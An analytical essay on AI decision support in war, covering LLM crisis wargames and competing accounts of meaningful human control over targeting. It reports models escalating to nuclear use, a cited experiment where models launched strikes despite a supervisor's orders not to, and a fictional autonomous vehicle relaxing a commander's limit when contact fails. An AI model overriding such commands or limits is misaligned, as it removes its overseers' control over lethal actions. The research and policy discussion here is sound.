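Suppose a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map, using a weapon that picks its own targets but can't tell a tank from a bulldozer. The soldier has to think about this before launching it. He can keep the weapon away from farms and building sites, launch it at night when civilian drivers are at home, or require matching readings from several sensors before it fires. If it still destroys a bulldozer, he took that risk knowingly, like someone who throws a grenade into a building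 from which the enemy is shooting. With a decision-support system, the person starts thinking only after the system has made a recommendation, and that recommendation frames the decision. Wood calls such systems the archetype of will-offloading, but adds that not all of them work this way and that design and training make a large difference.

The distinction is useful because it concerns what a person does with a system rather than how automated the system is. But it assumes that the person's will forms before a machine is involved, which is often untrue in a modern headquarters. The soldier may have chosen that square of the map because Maven showed tanks there. His weapon then extends a will that another program helped to form. Wood's account requires him to understand the weapon's limits, and by the same reasoning he should understand the limits of the program that helped him decide where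 to send it.

### The second of three plans

A hypothetical commander must stop an enemy column from crossing a river by dawn. The software shows three plans. The first destroys the bridge and scores 84, the second strikes the column on the road and scores 81, and the third shells the wood where the column is resting and scores 77. She picks the second.

In one version, she had told her staff beforehand that the bridge must survive because it is the only way to the hospital. In another, she had no view about the bridge and chose the second plan because the screen showed two predicted civilian deaths for it and nine for the first. If the two predictions were swapped, she would still refuse to destroy the bridge in the first version, but would probably destroy it in the second. With the original predictions, the click, the plan and the log entry are the same in both versions, so nobody can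 tell from a record of what she approved which one happened.

Wood's distinction separates the two stories well. In the story where the commander had the hospital in mind, she used the software to carry out her own aim. In the other, she came close to offloading her judgement, even though she rejected the top recommendation. Like any decent commander, she cared about the predicted deaths, but she had nothing to compare the figures with. Her rejection of the first plan is little evidence of independence, since the way the screen presented the three plans may have steered her to the second.

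Defenders of distributed agency can find the system's influence even in the story about the hospital. The software inferred that the column meant to cross and estimated when it would arrive. It also left out other plans, such as blocking the road on the far bank, or waiting. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS, a US military research institute, describes people in this position as working within "machine-curated options". The commander supplied the reason for her choice, but her understanding of the situation came largely from the screen. Intelligence officers could have put her in the same position, though she could then have asked them how they knew where the column was going.

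The claim that people and systems decide together accurately describes how her options came about, but it is misleading about the choice between them. She made that choice, and she can be asked why she didn't refuse all three plans, as she could have. A fair questioner would also ask what she knew about the plans she never saw and who decided to show her only three.

No one can tell from the outcome how good her judgement was because, as Pfaff notes, the best available plan may fail and a plan based on a false correlation may succeed. The software will still record that she preferred the road to the bridge. If engineers train the next version on such choices, a commander at another river may find a strike on the road ranked first. The hospital isn't in the log, so that commander won't know why the strike is ranked first or that the reason may not apply.

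## AI advice on starting and escalating wars

The commander at the river had to stop a column in a war that someone else had decided to fight. Before commanders face such tasks, national leaders and their advisers decide whether to use force, what an opponent's troop movements mean, and whether to answer an attack with a larger one.

*Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways in which AI could affect decisions to start or escalate a war. Automated defences could start a conflict by themselves, for example if one responds to a cyberattack or if two navies' underwater drones react to each other. Alternatively, a decision-support system could advise leaders, who would still decide.

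### What leaders could use

A program could warn that an attack is coming, predict how an opponent will respond, draft an options paper or play the opponent in a rehearsal. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) imagine a staff officer at US European Command who gives a language model reports of Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack.

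Erskine and Miller cite reports that the consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with US special forces have tested systems that predict an adversary's attacks. Scale AI offers Defense Llama, a language model that it promotes for planning operations and understanding an adversary's vulnerabilities. So far, AI is known to influence decisions to go to war only indirectly, through intelligence work, but Erskine and Miller call a more direct role "imminent and inevitable."

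*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A state could keep that promise and still let software write the assessment that persuades its leader to launch.

### Too few wars to learn from

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that commercial AI succeeds because companies have plenty of data, many chances to train their systems, and laws that people generally obey. In war, information is unreliable, events are rare, and no authority stands above the two sides. An online shop can find out within a day whether its recommendations led to sales, but no two states have ever fought a nuclear war with each other, so a program that predicts how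 one would start has no cases to learn from.

Parts of Lindsay's essay, which dates from about 2023, now look too sceptical. Lindsay jokes that war at machine speed is ten years away and always will be, but Maven has since spread through the US military. The argument about the conditions that suit AI holds up well, though. Armed forces have mostly adopted AI in targeting, where staffs make similar decisions thousands of times with a lot of sensor data.

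Forecasts of rare events are also hard to check. Few governments face ten comparable crises in a generation, and even ten might not show whether a program's forecasts were accurate. Suppose a program put the chance of an attack at 70 percent in each of ten crises, and an attack followed in seven of them. The result would match the forecasts exactly, but if the true chance had been only 50 percent each time, there would still have been a 17 percent chance of seven or more attacks.

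Acting on a forecast also changes what happens next. If a government mobilises after a warning and no invasion comes, the warning may have been false, or the mobilisation may have deterred the attack. If the mobilisation frightens the neighbour into attacking first, the forecast will appear to have been right. Opponents can also manipulate the forecast. A state that learns that its rival's software counts field hospitals near the border can put up empty ones as a bluff, or hide the real ones.

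Even with better data, someone would have to define success. In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) points out that Ukraine's success could mean recovering Crimea, recovering everything Russia has taken since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. A program would give a different probability for each. Renic also discusses NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya. Software would surely have correctly predicted a quick military victory, but the country then collapsed. Whether that war is labelled a success in the training data depends on how much of the aftermath the labeller considers.

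### Making sense of an opponent

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Orienting means making sense of what one has observed, using experience, culture and earlier analysis. In *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (2022), James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, accepts that machines can help with narrower tasks but argues that they can't reliably help people orient themselves in a strategic situation, let alone do it for them. Wars keep producing new situations, and people interpret those with emotion and rules of thumb as well as logic.

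Johnson adds that AI used only on the battlefield would still have effects beyond it. If a drone's software mistakes a patrol boat for an attacker and the drone sinks it, two governments face a crisis the same day.

The argument predates today's language models, which readily write assessments of an opponent's fears and intentions. Experiments can partly test how good those assessments are, and since 2024 researchers have tested language models in a series of simulated crises.

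### The first wargames with language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model at a time play all eight countries in an invented world for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers scored the actions by severity: −2 for de-escalation, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear attack. They ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, including a neutral one in which no country had attacked another at the start.

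| Model, neutral scenario | Average escalation score | Nuclear actions per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.87 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.10 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4 | 9.78 | 0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.79 | 0 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.44 | 0.4 |

All five models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated over the 14 days in any scenario. In some runs, escalation rose by more than half in a single day, in ways the researchers could not predict. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the further training that makes models safer and better at following instructions, once justified a nuclear attack by writing, "We have it! Let's use it." The gap between its behaviour and GPT-4's suggests that this training matters a great deal.

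The average score counts one nuclear attack the same as 15 acts of posturing, so GPT-3.5 scored about as high as GPT-4-Base, although the base model took 17 times as many nuclear actions. A ministry that compared models by this score alone could treat the two as equally dangerous.

Rivera and colleagues' study had no human players. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to play advisers to a US president in a crisis with China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models then simulated teams facing the same crisis. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The newer models matched the experts less closely, though this doesn't mean their choices were worse.

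Some of the differences would matter in a real crisis. Adding the president's instructions to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, even though those instructions included avoiding escalation. Describing the simulated advisers as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their recommendations, and their discussions kept up what the researchers call a "farcical harmony". A staff that used these models to rehearse against a reckless leader and a cautious one would have seen much the same behaviour from both.

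### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are now old models, play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and announced what it intended to do. Both sides then acted simultaneously, and their actions could differ from their announcements. The options ranged from total surrender to all-out nuclear war.

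Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on or near a battlefield, were used in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear attack on the opponent's homeland. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, which a rule simulating accidents raised to the maximum. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing.

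GPT-5.2 was much more likely to use nuclear weapons in games with a deadline. Without one, it crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of games and lost every game against another model. With one, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75 percent. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Still, a test without time pressure would have given a misleading picture of this model.

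The rules explain part of the escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action in a turn generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. GPT-5.2 showed restraint and lost. The territory rule rewarded behaviour that a real government might want to avoid, as did the points that Corbett's simulated squads earned for approaching the enemy. Real leaders can sometimes gain by escalating too, but they don't know how much a given escalation will gain them.

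The games also give some evidence on Johnson's argument. The models often described each other accurately, and in games without deadlines Claude's predictions were off by an average of only 85 points on a scale where all-out war is 1,000. The models' predictions were worse when an opponent's behaviour changed. In one game, after GPT-5.2 had acted with restraint for 18 turns, Gemini predicted that it would stick to conventional forces on the next turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. Gemini had some understanding of its opponent, but too much of it was a summary of past turns. Human analysts also make this mistake, and Payne's games had no human players, so they can't show whether humans make it less often.

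### How much depends on the question

Jensen and colleagues used a simpler test with many more answers. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models gave about 380,000 answers to versions of them. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Models recommended a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 percent of answers and nuclear use in under 2 percent.

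Payne's 95 percent is much higher partly because it is a share of whole games rather than single answers. Games in Payne's tournament contained about 31 choices on average. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include it. A model that rarely recommends nuclear use in a single answer can therefore still take part in a nuclear war over a long crisis. The rest of the gap between the two figures probably comes from differences in the rules, the opponents and the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use to Jensen and colleagues, while the slightly older Claude Sonnet 4 crossed the tactical threshold in 86 percent of its games against other models and itself.

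The models often gave different advice when asked the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. A leader who reads only one answer can't see this variation. An adviser who already favours a nuclear threat could keep asking until the software recommends one, then present the result as independent advice.

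Recommendations also depended on which country the model was advising. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Someone using a model to simulate North Korea cannot tell from the percentage alone whether it reflects the country's doctrine or a stereotype.

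Wording and language also affect how models respond. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All of them, including Claude Opus 4.7, the least escalatory, escalated more when the scenario was framed around coercion. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the same nuclear decision in different languages. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer a direct question about launching, but all nine took part when the decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

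Elbaum and Panter see this sensitivity as a way to reduce escalation. They reran part of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57 percent and nuclear actions to zero. Reducing the randomness of the model's answers cut the score by up to 48 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

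The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model, with ten runs per setting, and the researchers didn't measure whether the countries achieved anything besides a lower score. A country that gave in to every demand would score very well. Models also don't always follow instructions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment with 12 models in which nuclear strikes went ahead despite a supervisor's commands not to launch them.

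If 50 words of instructions can more than halve escalation, whoever writes them has a large influence on the advice, and could also raise escalation with different wording. The leader who reads the advice should therefore see the instructions and, ideally, the answers that other instructions produced.

### What a simulated crisis can show

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) objects to treating any of these games as evidence about how people would fight a nuclear war. Militaries run wargames to study human judgement, but a game between two language models provides data only about language models. This is a good reason not to use Payne's percentages to estimate the risk of war, but a weaker objection to using the games to learn what advice a headquarters might receive.

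Panda and Reddie also suggest that language models escalate because of the writing they are trained on. The classics of nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with much less about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials voice their doubts in private, so those doubts are missing from the training text. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different texts.

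Games push people towards action as well, according to an essay in War on the Rocks. A player who has given up a day to manage a crisis may want to do something rather than wait. So some of the models' escalation may come from the game format. But Rivera and colleagues cite studies in which people playing similar wargames were more cautious than their models.

The multiple-choice format also limits the possible answers. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of prompts with "none of the above" as an option, models chose it in 19 percent of the escalation answers. Across all the topics tested, the alternatives the models proposed were mostly combinations of the listed options or conditional versions of them, such as diplomacy with a threat in reserve. A real option paper can include these alternatives, so multiple-choice results are a rough guide to its contents.

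### Whether machine advice could slow a rush to war

The most sustained work on AI in decisions to use force comes from a project that Toni Erskine led at the Australian National University from 2022 to 2025, with funding from Australia's defence department. Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* sets out four concerns, based on scholarship and workshops rather than measurements. Machines could displace human judgement and upset deterrence. Leaders could defer to them and lose their own expertise. Opaque advice could undermine the legitimacy of a war, since a parliament can't properly question a forecast that the minister can't explain. AI could also change who answers to whom inside a government.

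Some of the project's advice is more specific. Benjamin Zala recommends that governments limit how they act on AI-assisted warnings of attack. They could move forces out of danger, for example, which does much less harm than a counterattack if the warning is false. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, expects adversaries to forgive a human error more readily than a machine's, so she advises states not to replace people with machines that are no more accurate. Payne's accident rule illustrates a related problem, because only the side that had the accident knew it was one, and its opponent saw a deliberate escalation. A government whose software fired by mistake would have to persuade a frightened enemy that it was a mistake, and the enemy couldn't check.

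Two other members of the project, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, argue that AI could make nuclear crises safer. Leaders often miss that an opponent is acting out of fear, and that their own moves may have caused that fear. Software that searches a large historical record and current reports might alert them to this. Wheeler and Holmes develop the idea through thought experiments on the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that alarmed Soviet officials.

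Renic, who is sceptical of AI advice, gives a strong version of the case for it. Leaders have a terrible record of predicting wars. They have fought out of revenge, fear and frustration, and have repeatedly expected quick victories. Russian and Western experts alike widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine in 2022. A program has no grudge and no career to protect, so a leader might learn from it that a war is unwinnable when no human adviser will say so.

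Renic replies that software would favour what it can count, such as tanks and money, over morale, will and luck. Counting tanks, for example, would have supported the experts' mistake about Ukraine. The larger worry is that a percentage encourages leaders to treat war as an engineering problem and to stop asking what a just peace would look like. A forecast needn't have that effect if leaders use it to test a plan they already doubt, but a leader who wants a war can use a favourable forecast to silence doubters.

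Payne's games contain a small test of Wheeler and Holmes's idea. In one game, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for plans to strike first, and chose to de-escalate. In another, it described "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" between the two sides, then chose a large nuclear campaign because backing down would look weak. Software can evidently produce the insight Wheeler and Holmes hope for, but may still recommend ignoring it.

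This suggests asking the program for something narrower than a recommendation. A leader could ask for the best explanation of the opponent's actions that assumes the opponent is afraid, the evidence that would distinguish this from a planned attack, and what could be lost by waiting a day to look for that evidence. Advisers can check each of these, and none requires the software to decide whether the war is worth fighting. This approach would slow a rush to war only if the leader is willing to wait, and Wheeler and Holmes themselves warn that relying on data could displace the direct contact through which leaders come to trust each other.

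## What would count as meaningful human control

A president who asks software only to explain an opponent's behaviour keeps far more control over the decision than an officer who approves a named target in 20 seconds, although a person formally decides in both cases. Diplomats and campaigners say the officer lacks meaningful human control. They broadly agree that such control requires more than a person's presence, but disagree about what else it requires.

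### A phrase made for autonomous weapons

The phrase entered the debate with *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns against harm from weapons. The British government had promised that weapons would "always be under human control", but its military doctrine called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its sensors, and said this could be legal. *Killer Robots* pointed out that a person would still set the parameters of even that aircraft's mission, so the promise ruled out very little. The paper asked for *meaningful* control, and for control over individual attacks.

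One proposal for meaningful human control has three requirements. The operator and the planners need information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the effects of the weapon and why a person or system suggested the target. A human operator must start the attack with a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

Autonomous weapons were the obvious threat in 2013 because they would remove the positive action by a person. Software that only advised a drone's crew would have left that action in place. But Article 36's demand for information about why a target was suggested also applies to advisory software. In a briefing for members of parliament, the group wrote that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them to (Article 36, 2015).

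The phrase spread quickly. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memo from Human Rights Watch and IHRC to delegates at UN weapons talks, described killer robots as weapons that would attack without meaningful human control. But many people dropped the words "over individual attacks" from the phrase. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that the shortened phrase could refer to control over a weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack.

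### Thirty seconds for a truck

An invented case helps to compare the main accounts of meaningful human control. A program recommends an immediate strike on a rocket truck parked in a village. Destroying the truck now is worth 10 points but will probably kill one villager. Waiting until it leaves the village would kill nobody, but is worth only 7 points because the truck might escape. The program subtracts 2 points for each expected civilian death, a weight that a contractor set two years ago. The immediate strike therefore scores 8, compared with 7 for waiting.

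An officer has 30 seconds to decide whether to approve a strike. She sees that the vehicle is a rocket truck, finds that nothing at its location is on the no-strike list, and approves the strike. She has never heard of the weight, and the screen doesn't show waiting as an option.

Suppose every estimate is right, the strike is lawful, and the recommendation is what her commander would have wanted. If anyone had asked him, he would have set the weight at 2.5, and the immediate strike would still have scored higher than waiting, by 7.5 to 7. At any weight above 3, waiting would have scored higher.

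By the standard Article 36 set in 2013, the officer did not have meaningful control. She took a positive action and her superiors can hold her to account, but she didn't know why the program suggested hitting this truck now rather than later.

### Whether the system follows human reasons

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), the most influential philosophical account, could give a different answer. It starts from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it would have responded to strong reasons against it and was their own. Someone under the influence of a powerful drug may fail the first condition, and someone who has been brainwashed may fail the second.

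Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn the first test into a condition called tracking. The whole system, including its human operators, must respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings. Getting the right answer once isn't enough, because it could happen by accident. They give the example of a tennis fan who sees Federer win on television, unaware that rain has stopped play and the channel is showing last year's final. Federer then wins this year's final too. The fan's belief that he won is true, but the fan would have believed it even if Federer had lost. An image classifier can also be right by accident. One program told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

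The contractor's weight also matches the one the commander wants only by accident. If the commander had cared more about the villagers and wanted a weight of 4, the program would still have recommended the immediate strike, so it doesn't track his reasons.

That doesn't settle the matter, because the reasons may belong to someone else, such as a designer, legislator or policy-maker. If the defence ministry debated the weight, chose 2 and told the contractor to use it, the system may track the ministry's reasons. Those reasons don't have to be good ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals.

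Their second condition is tracing. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) summarises it as requiring at least one person to understand what the system can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. That person need not be present when the system acts. A drunk driver who can no longer drive safely is still responsible for a crash because he chose to drink. Similarly, responsibility for the villager's death may trace back to the contractor if he knew that his number could decide such cases and accepted that. If he typed 2 as a placeholder and expected someone to replace it, he doesn't meet the condition, and perhaps nobody does.

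Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users must check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make that check possible. An officer who skipped a briefing on the weights would share the blame. An officer who had no way to learn that the weights existed is more like the hiring manager in an example Kozlovski discusses. The manager rejects an applicant because an accredited program recommended it, without knowing that the program is racially biased. He can explain why he followed the program, but not why it recommended rejecting her.

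On this account, the 30-second approval can count as meaningful human control if the ministry or the contractor met the account's requirements two years earlier. They would then be the people in control, and the officer would add very little. This is a sensible way to allocate responsibility, but it means that meaningful human control does not guarantee a careful decision about each attack.

A system can also follow some human reasons and miss others. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes systems that respond perfectly to immediate reasons but not to more distant ones. In the village, the staff asked for rocket trucks to be destroyed quickly, and the program does exactly that. If the campaign depends on the villagers' support, the program may still work against the general's aim.

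### Time to catch a mistake

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, apply the requirement of meaningful human control to decision-support systems. They want people to act as a fail-safe, be accountable, and exercise moral agency. They argue that a person who makes the final decision can't act as a fail-safe without the time or the means to find an error.

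Their condition adapts the Red Cross's 2021 position on autonomous weapons. Decision-makers must be able to check whether the system's reports are true, form a well-informed judgement of its recommendation, assess the likely effects of acting on it, and filter out bad advice. The officer fails this condition. In 30 seconds she could have noticed if the truck had been a bus, but not if the forecast of one death had been wrong. She fails even though the forecast was right, because a fail-safe is meant for cases in which the system is wrong.

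Amoroso and colleagues distinguish inherent time pressure from pressure induced by superiors. Pressure is inherent when, for example, a nuclear missile will land less than 30 minutes after launch. Superiors induce it when they expect people to keep up with the machine, as officers reported from Gaza. They can end induced pressure with an order, but not inherent pressure.

Faster software may not help with inherent pressure either. Suppose a new warning system detects a launch three minutes sooner, but its alarms are so hard to interpret that officers need five extra minutes to check one. The country's leaders then have two minutes less than before. Skipping the check would save time, but even a very accurate system might report an attack that isn't happening.

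Amoroso and colleagues propose displays that slow people down at high-stakes decisions, a clear division of responsibility along the chain of command, and training that teaches users scepticism as well as procedure. None of these remedies determines who should set the weight. An officer with ten minutes, a full explanation of the weight and a real chance to refuse could meet their condition even if a contractor had chosen the weight.

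### Control before and after the approval

In *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (2025), Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that people have to build in human involvement from before development until after use, rather than rely on it only at the end of the targeting process. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit from Bode's team and 49 outside participants, turns this into advice for nine stages of a system's life. The toolkit's preferred term is "human agency", defined as the capacity to understand and foresee what a system will do in its context, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that affects the system's use.

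Political leaders would first decide what the system is for and how much risk is acceptable. Developers would record the limits of the training data, and buyers would make sure that the vendor's priorities didn't replace the military's. Independent testers would check the system and recheck it after updates. Commanders would be able to slow, override or switch off the system. Opinio Juris' *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026) stresses that this process is a loop rather than a series of steps, because questions such as accountability arise throughout.

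On this account the officer has a little agency because she could have refused, but she understood little of the system and had hardly any time to deliberate. The larger failure came earlier, when a contractor made a moral choice that nobody reviewed during purchase, testing or two years of use. The toolkit warns that decisions made at earlier stages may leave commanders with less agency than they think they have, and her commander is a good example.

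The toolkit lists 54 practices but doesn't specify which of them a military must follow before it may use a system, so it is hard to decide when a military has done enough. It could adopt 50 of them and leave out the ones that would have revealed the weight.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that "control" is the wrong aim because it implies close supervision, which wastes the speed of autonomous systems and relies on radio links that an enemy can jam. Many Western armies already practise mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the desired result and the limits, and subordinates work out how to achieve them. Hepworth and colleagues would treat machines as such subordinates.

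In a fictional example from Hepworth and colleagues, a robotic vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes and tells the vehicle to consult him if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 percent. The vehicle's message to the commander doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour, and he approves it afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues present the vehicle's decision as the initiative a good human subordinate would show.

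The decision was sensible for an ambulance, but the example weakens their argument about weapons. If a machine may relax a limit when it loses contact, that limit protects least when the enemy is jamming the radio. Human subordinates sometimes exceed their orders too, but their commanders know them and have trained with them, and Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust doesn't extend to machines. Devitt's earlier *Meaningful human command* (2023) relies more on limits fixed beforehand. It proposes that commanders write "advance control directives" before deployment, setting out what a system may do in various situations. These are modelled on the documents in which patients state what care they would accept if they became unable to decide.

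The officer's 30 seconds matter much less under the test of meaningful human command. If her commander had chosen the weight as part of his instructions, she would only be carrying out his intent. But the contractor chose it, so the strike fails this test as well. If the commander set the weight at 2.5 in a short briefing, the strike would pass this test but still not meet Amoroso and colleagues' condition.

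### What an army would have to do

These accounts lead to five practical conditions, and an army could measure each of them at least in part.

| Condition | Accounts that need it most | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Authority over weights and thresholds | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven; Hepworth and colleagues | How many past recommendations change when the commander sets the numbers |
| Enough time per decision | Amoroso and colleagues | Time the necessary checks take, compared with time available |
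| Power to refuse | Amoroso and colleagues; The AutoPractices Project | Share of planted errors that officers stop |
| Knowledge of how the system fails | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven; The AutoPractices Project | How well users predict its errors |
| Records that allow reconstruction | Article 36; The AutoPractices Project | Share of past decisions that outsiders can rebuild |

A named commander, rather than the officer at the screen, should approve the weight, with a date for review. If every officer could change it during a shift, the villagers' protection would depend on who was on duty. The staff could rerun last month's recommendations with the commander's preferred weight and with several others. If 5 in 1,000 recommendations change at a weight of 2.5 but 200 in 1,000 change at 4, he knows how much the recommendations depend on his choice.

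The time an officer needs depends on what she has to check. Suppose it takes 20 seconds to examine the picture, a minute to read why the program chose this target, and four minutes to find out who is nearby. If she has 30 seconds, she can examine only the picture. At that pace one officer can handle 120 recommendations an hour, but fully checking that many would take 11 officers. A headquarters that can't spare them would have to consider fewer targets.

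Even with a "reject" button, officers can't really refuse the software's recommendations if doing so ruins their careers. Amoroso and colleagues cite the argument that an officer who overrides the software takes the blame if that goes wrong, while one who follows it can blame the software. For control to be meaningful, superiors would have to stop punishing mistaken refusals more harshly than mistaken approvals. Counting refusals is a poor way to check for control, because a very good system should produce few of them. Planting errors in a realistic exercise is a better test. An officer who misses all 20 planted errors probably catches fewer than one in seven.

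To test whether officers know how the system fails, trainers could show them new cases and ask where it will go wrong before revealing its answers. The AutoPractices toolkit recommends both training on unusual cases and built-in cues that the system isn't working as planned. An officer who knows that the software undercounts people indoors can spend her few minutes checking the indoor count.

The toolkit compares good records to the black boxes on airliners. In the truck case, a log with only the officer's name and the time of approval would not show the weight or the option of waiting. A useful log would also include the version of the model, the scores of the alternatives and what the screen displayed. Investigators could test the log by trying to rebuild a sample of decisions without help from the staff who made them.

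Some parts of control are much harder to measure. No test can establish, for example, that a contractor properly understood his moral responsibility. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partly automated driving, combines questionnaires with data on drivers' behaviour. Armies could use the same method, but they would need both kinds of data, because an officer can feel in control of a decision even if she never saw the alternatives. Control is harder still to measure in military command. Hepworth and colleagues write that researchers measure shared understanding only on the human side, and that nobody has defined it for the machine.

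### Whether the term is too vague

Critics have long complained that "meaningful human control" has no agreed meaning, so policy-makers and engineers can't derive rules from it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote their paper partly to fix this. But Kozlovski notes that their framework deliberately leaves open what it means to "understand" a system, so that it can fit everything from surgical robots to drones. A military could exploit this by claiming that a one-hour course is enough to understand a system.

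"Meaningful" is a vague standard, and the best way to make it precise is to write practical conditions into the rules for each kind of system. For example, the rules could require five minutes for review, a named approver for every weight, and reviewers who catch at least 15 of 20 planted errors. People will still disagree about whether 15 is enough, but a better definition wouldn't settle that, because they disagree about how much risk to accept.

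Kozlovski raises a deeper problem. Reasons don't always pick out one best option. Someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist may find that neither is better, without the two being exactly equal. In such a case, a system can't simply follow the balance of reasons. The choice between killing the villager to make sure the rockets don't escape and sparing her at the risk that they do may be another example. One decent commander might choose a weight of 2 and another 4. The formula ranks one option first with either weight, so the officer sees a ranking even though the reasons left the choice open.

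Kozlovski leaves the solution to future research. The program could partly solve the problem by testing a range of weights that reasonable commanders might hold. If the top plan stays the same, the officer need not worry much about the exact weight. If it changes, as it does here at a weight of 3, the screen should show both plans and the downsides of each. People would then spend their limited time on the cases that most need their judgement.

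### Whether it demands more than people ever had

Gun crews have long fired at targets they couldn't see, and commanders approve plans based on staff work they haven't checked. If these practices are acceptable, it seems unfair to demand that an officer understand a program's weights. Scholars disagree about how close to the attack human control must be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite one who thinks NATO's existing targeting procedures can preserve human control, and others who insist that a person must decide to start each attack shortly before it happens.

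The objection succeeds against the idea that one person must know everything. Few gun crews knew the longer-term effects of their fire. Article 36's list includes those effects, although it covers planners as well as operators. The objection is less effective against tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a pilot has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. A gun crew likewise relies on an observer who has seen the target and can answer for the report. The contractor, however, never saw the village and may not know that anyone still uses his number. The officer doesn't need more control than a gunner had, but somebody has to have considered this kind of case and be answerable for it.

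Past practice is also a doubtful standard. If automated air defence has already lowered expectations of human control, as Bode argues, a rule that required only as much control as before could make that reduced level permanent.

### Whether it would forbid systems that save lives

Accounts of meaningful human control don't generally require minutes of thought before each shot. A ship's defences may have only seconds to shoot down a missile, and a five-minute delay could kill the crew. Article 36 discussed such defences in 2013 and noted the argument that operators keep control by understanding the sensors and limiting where and for how long the system runs. Commanders can set those limits in advance, when they have time.

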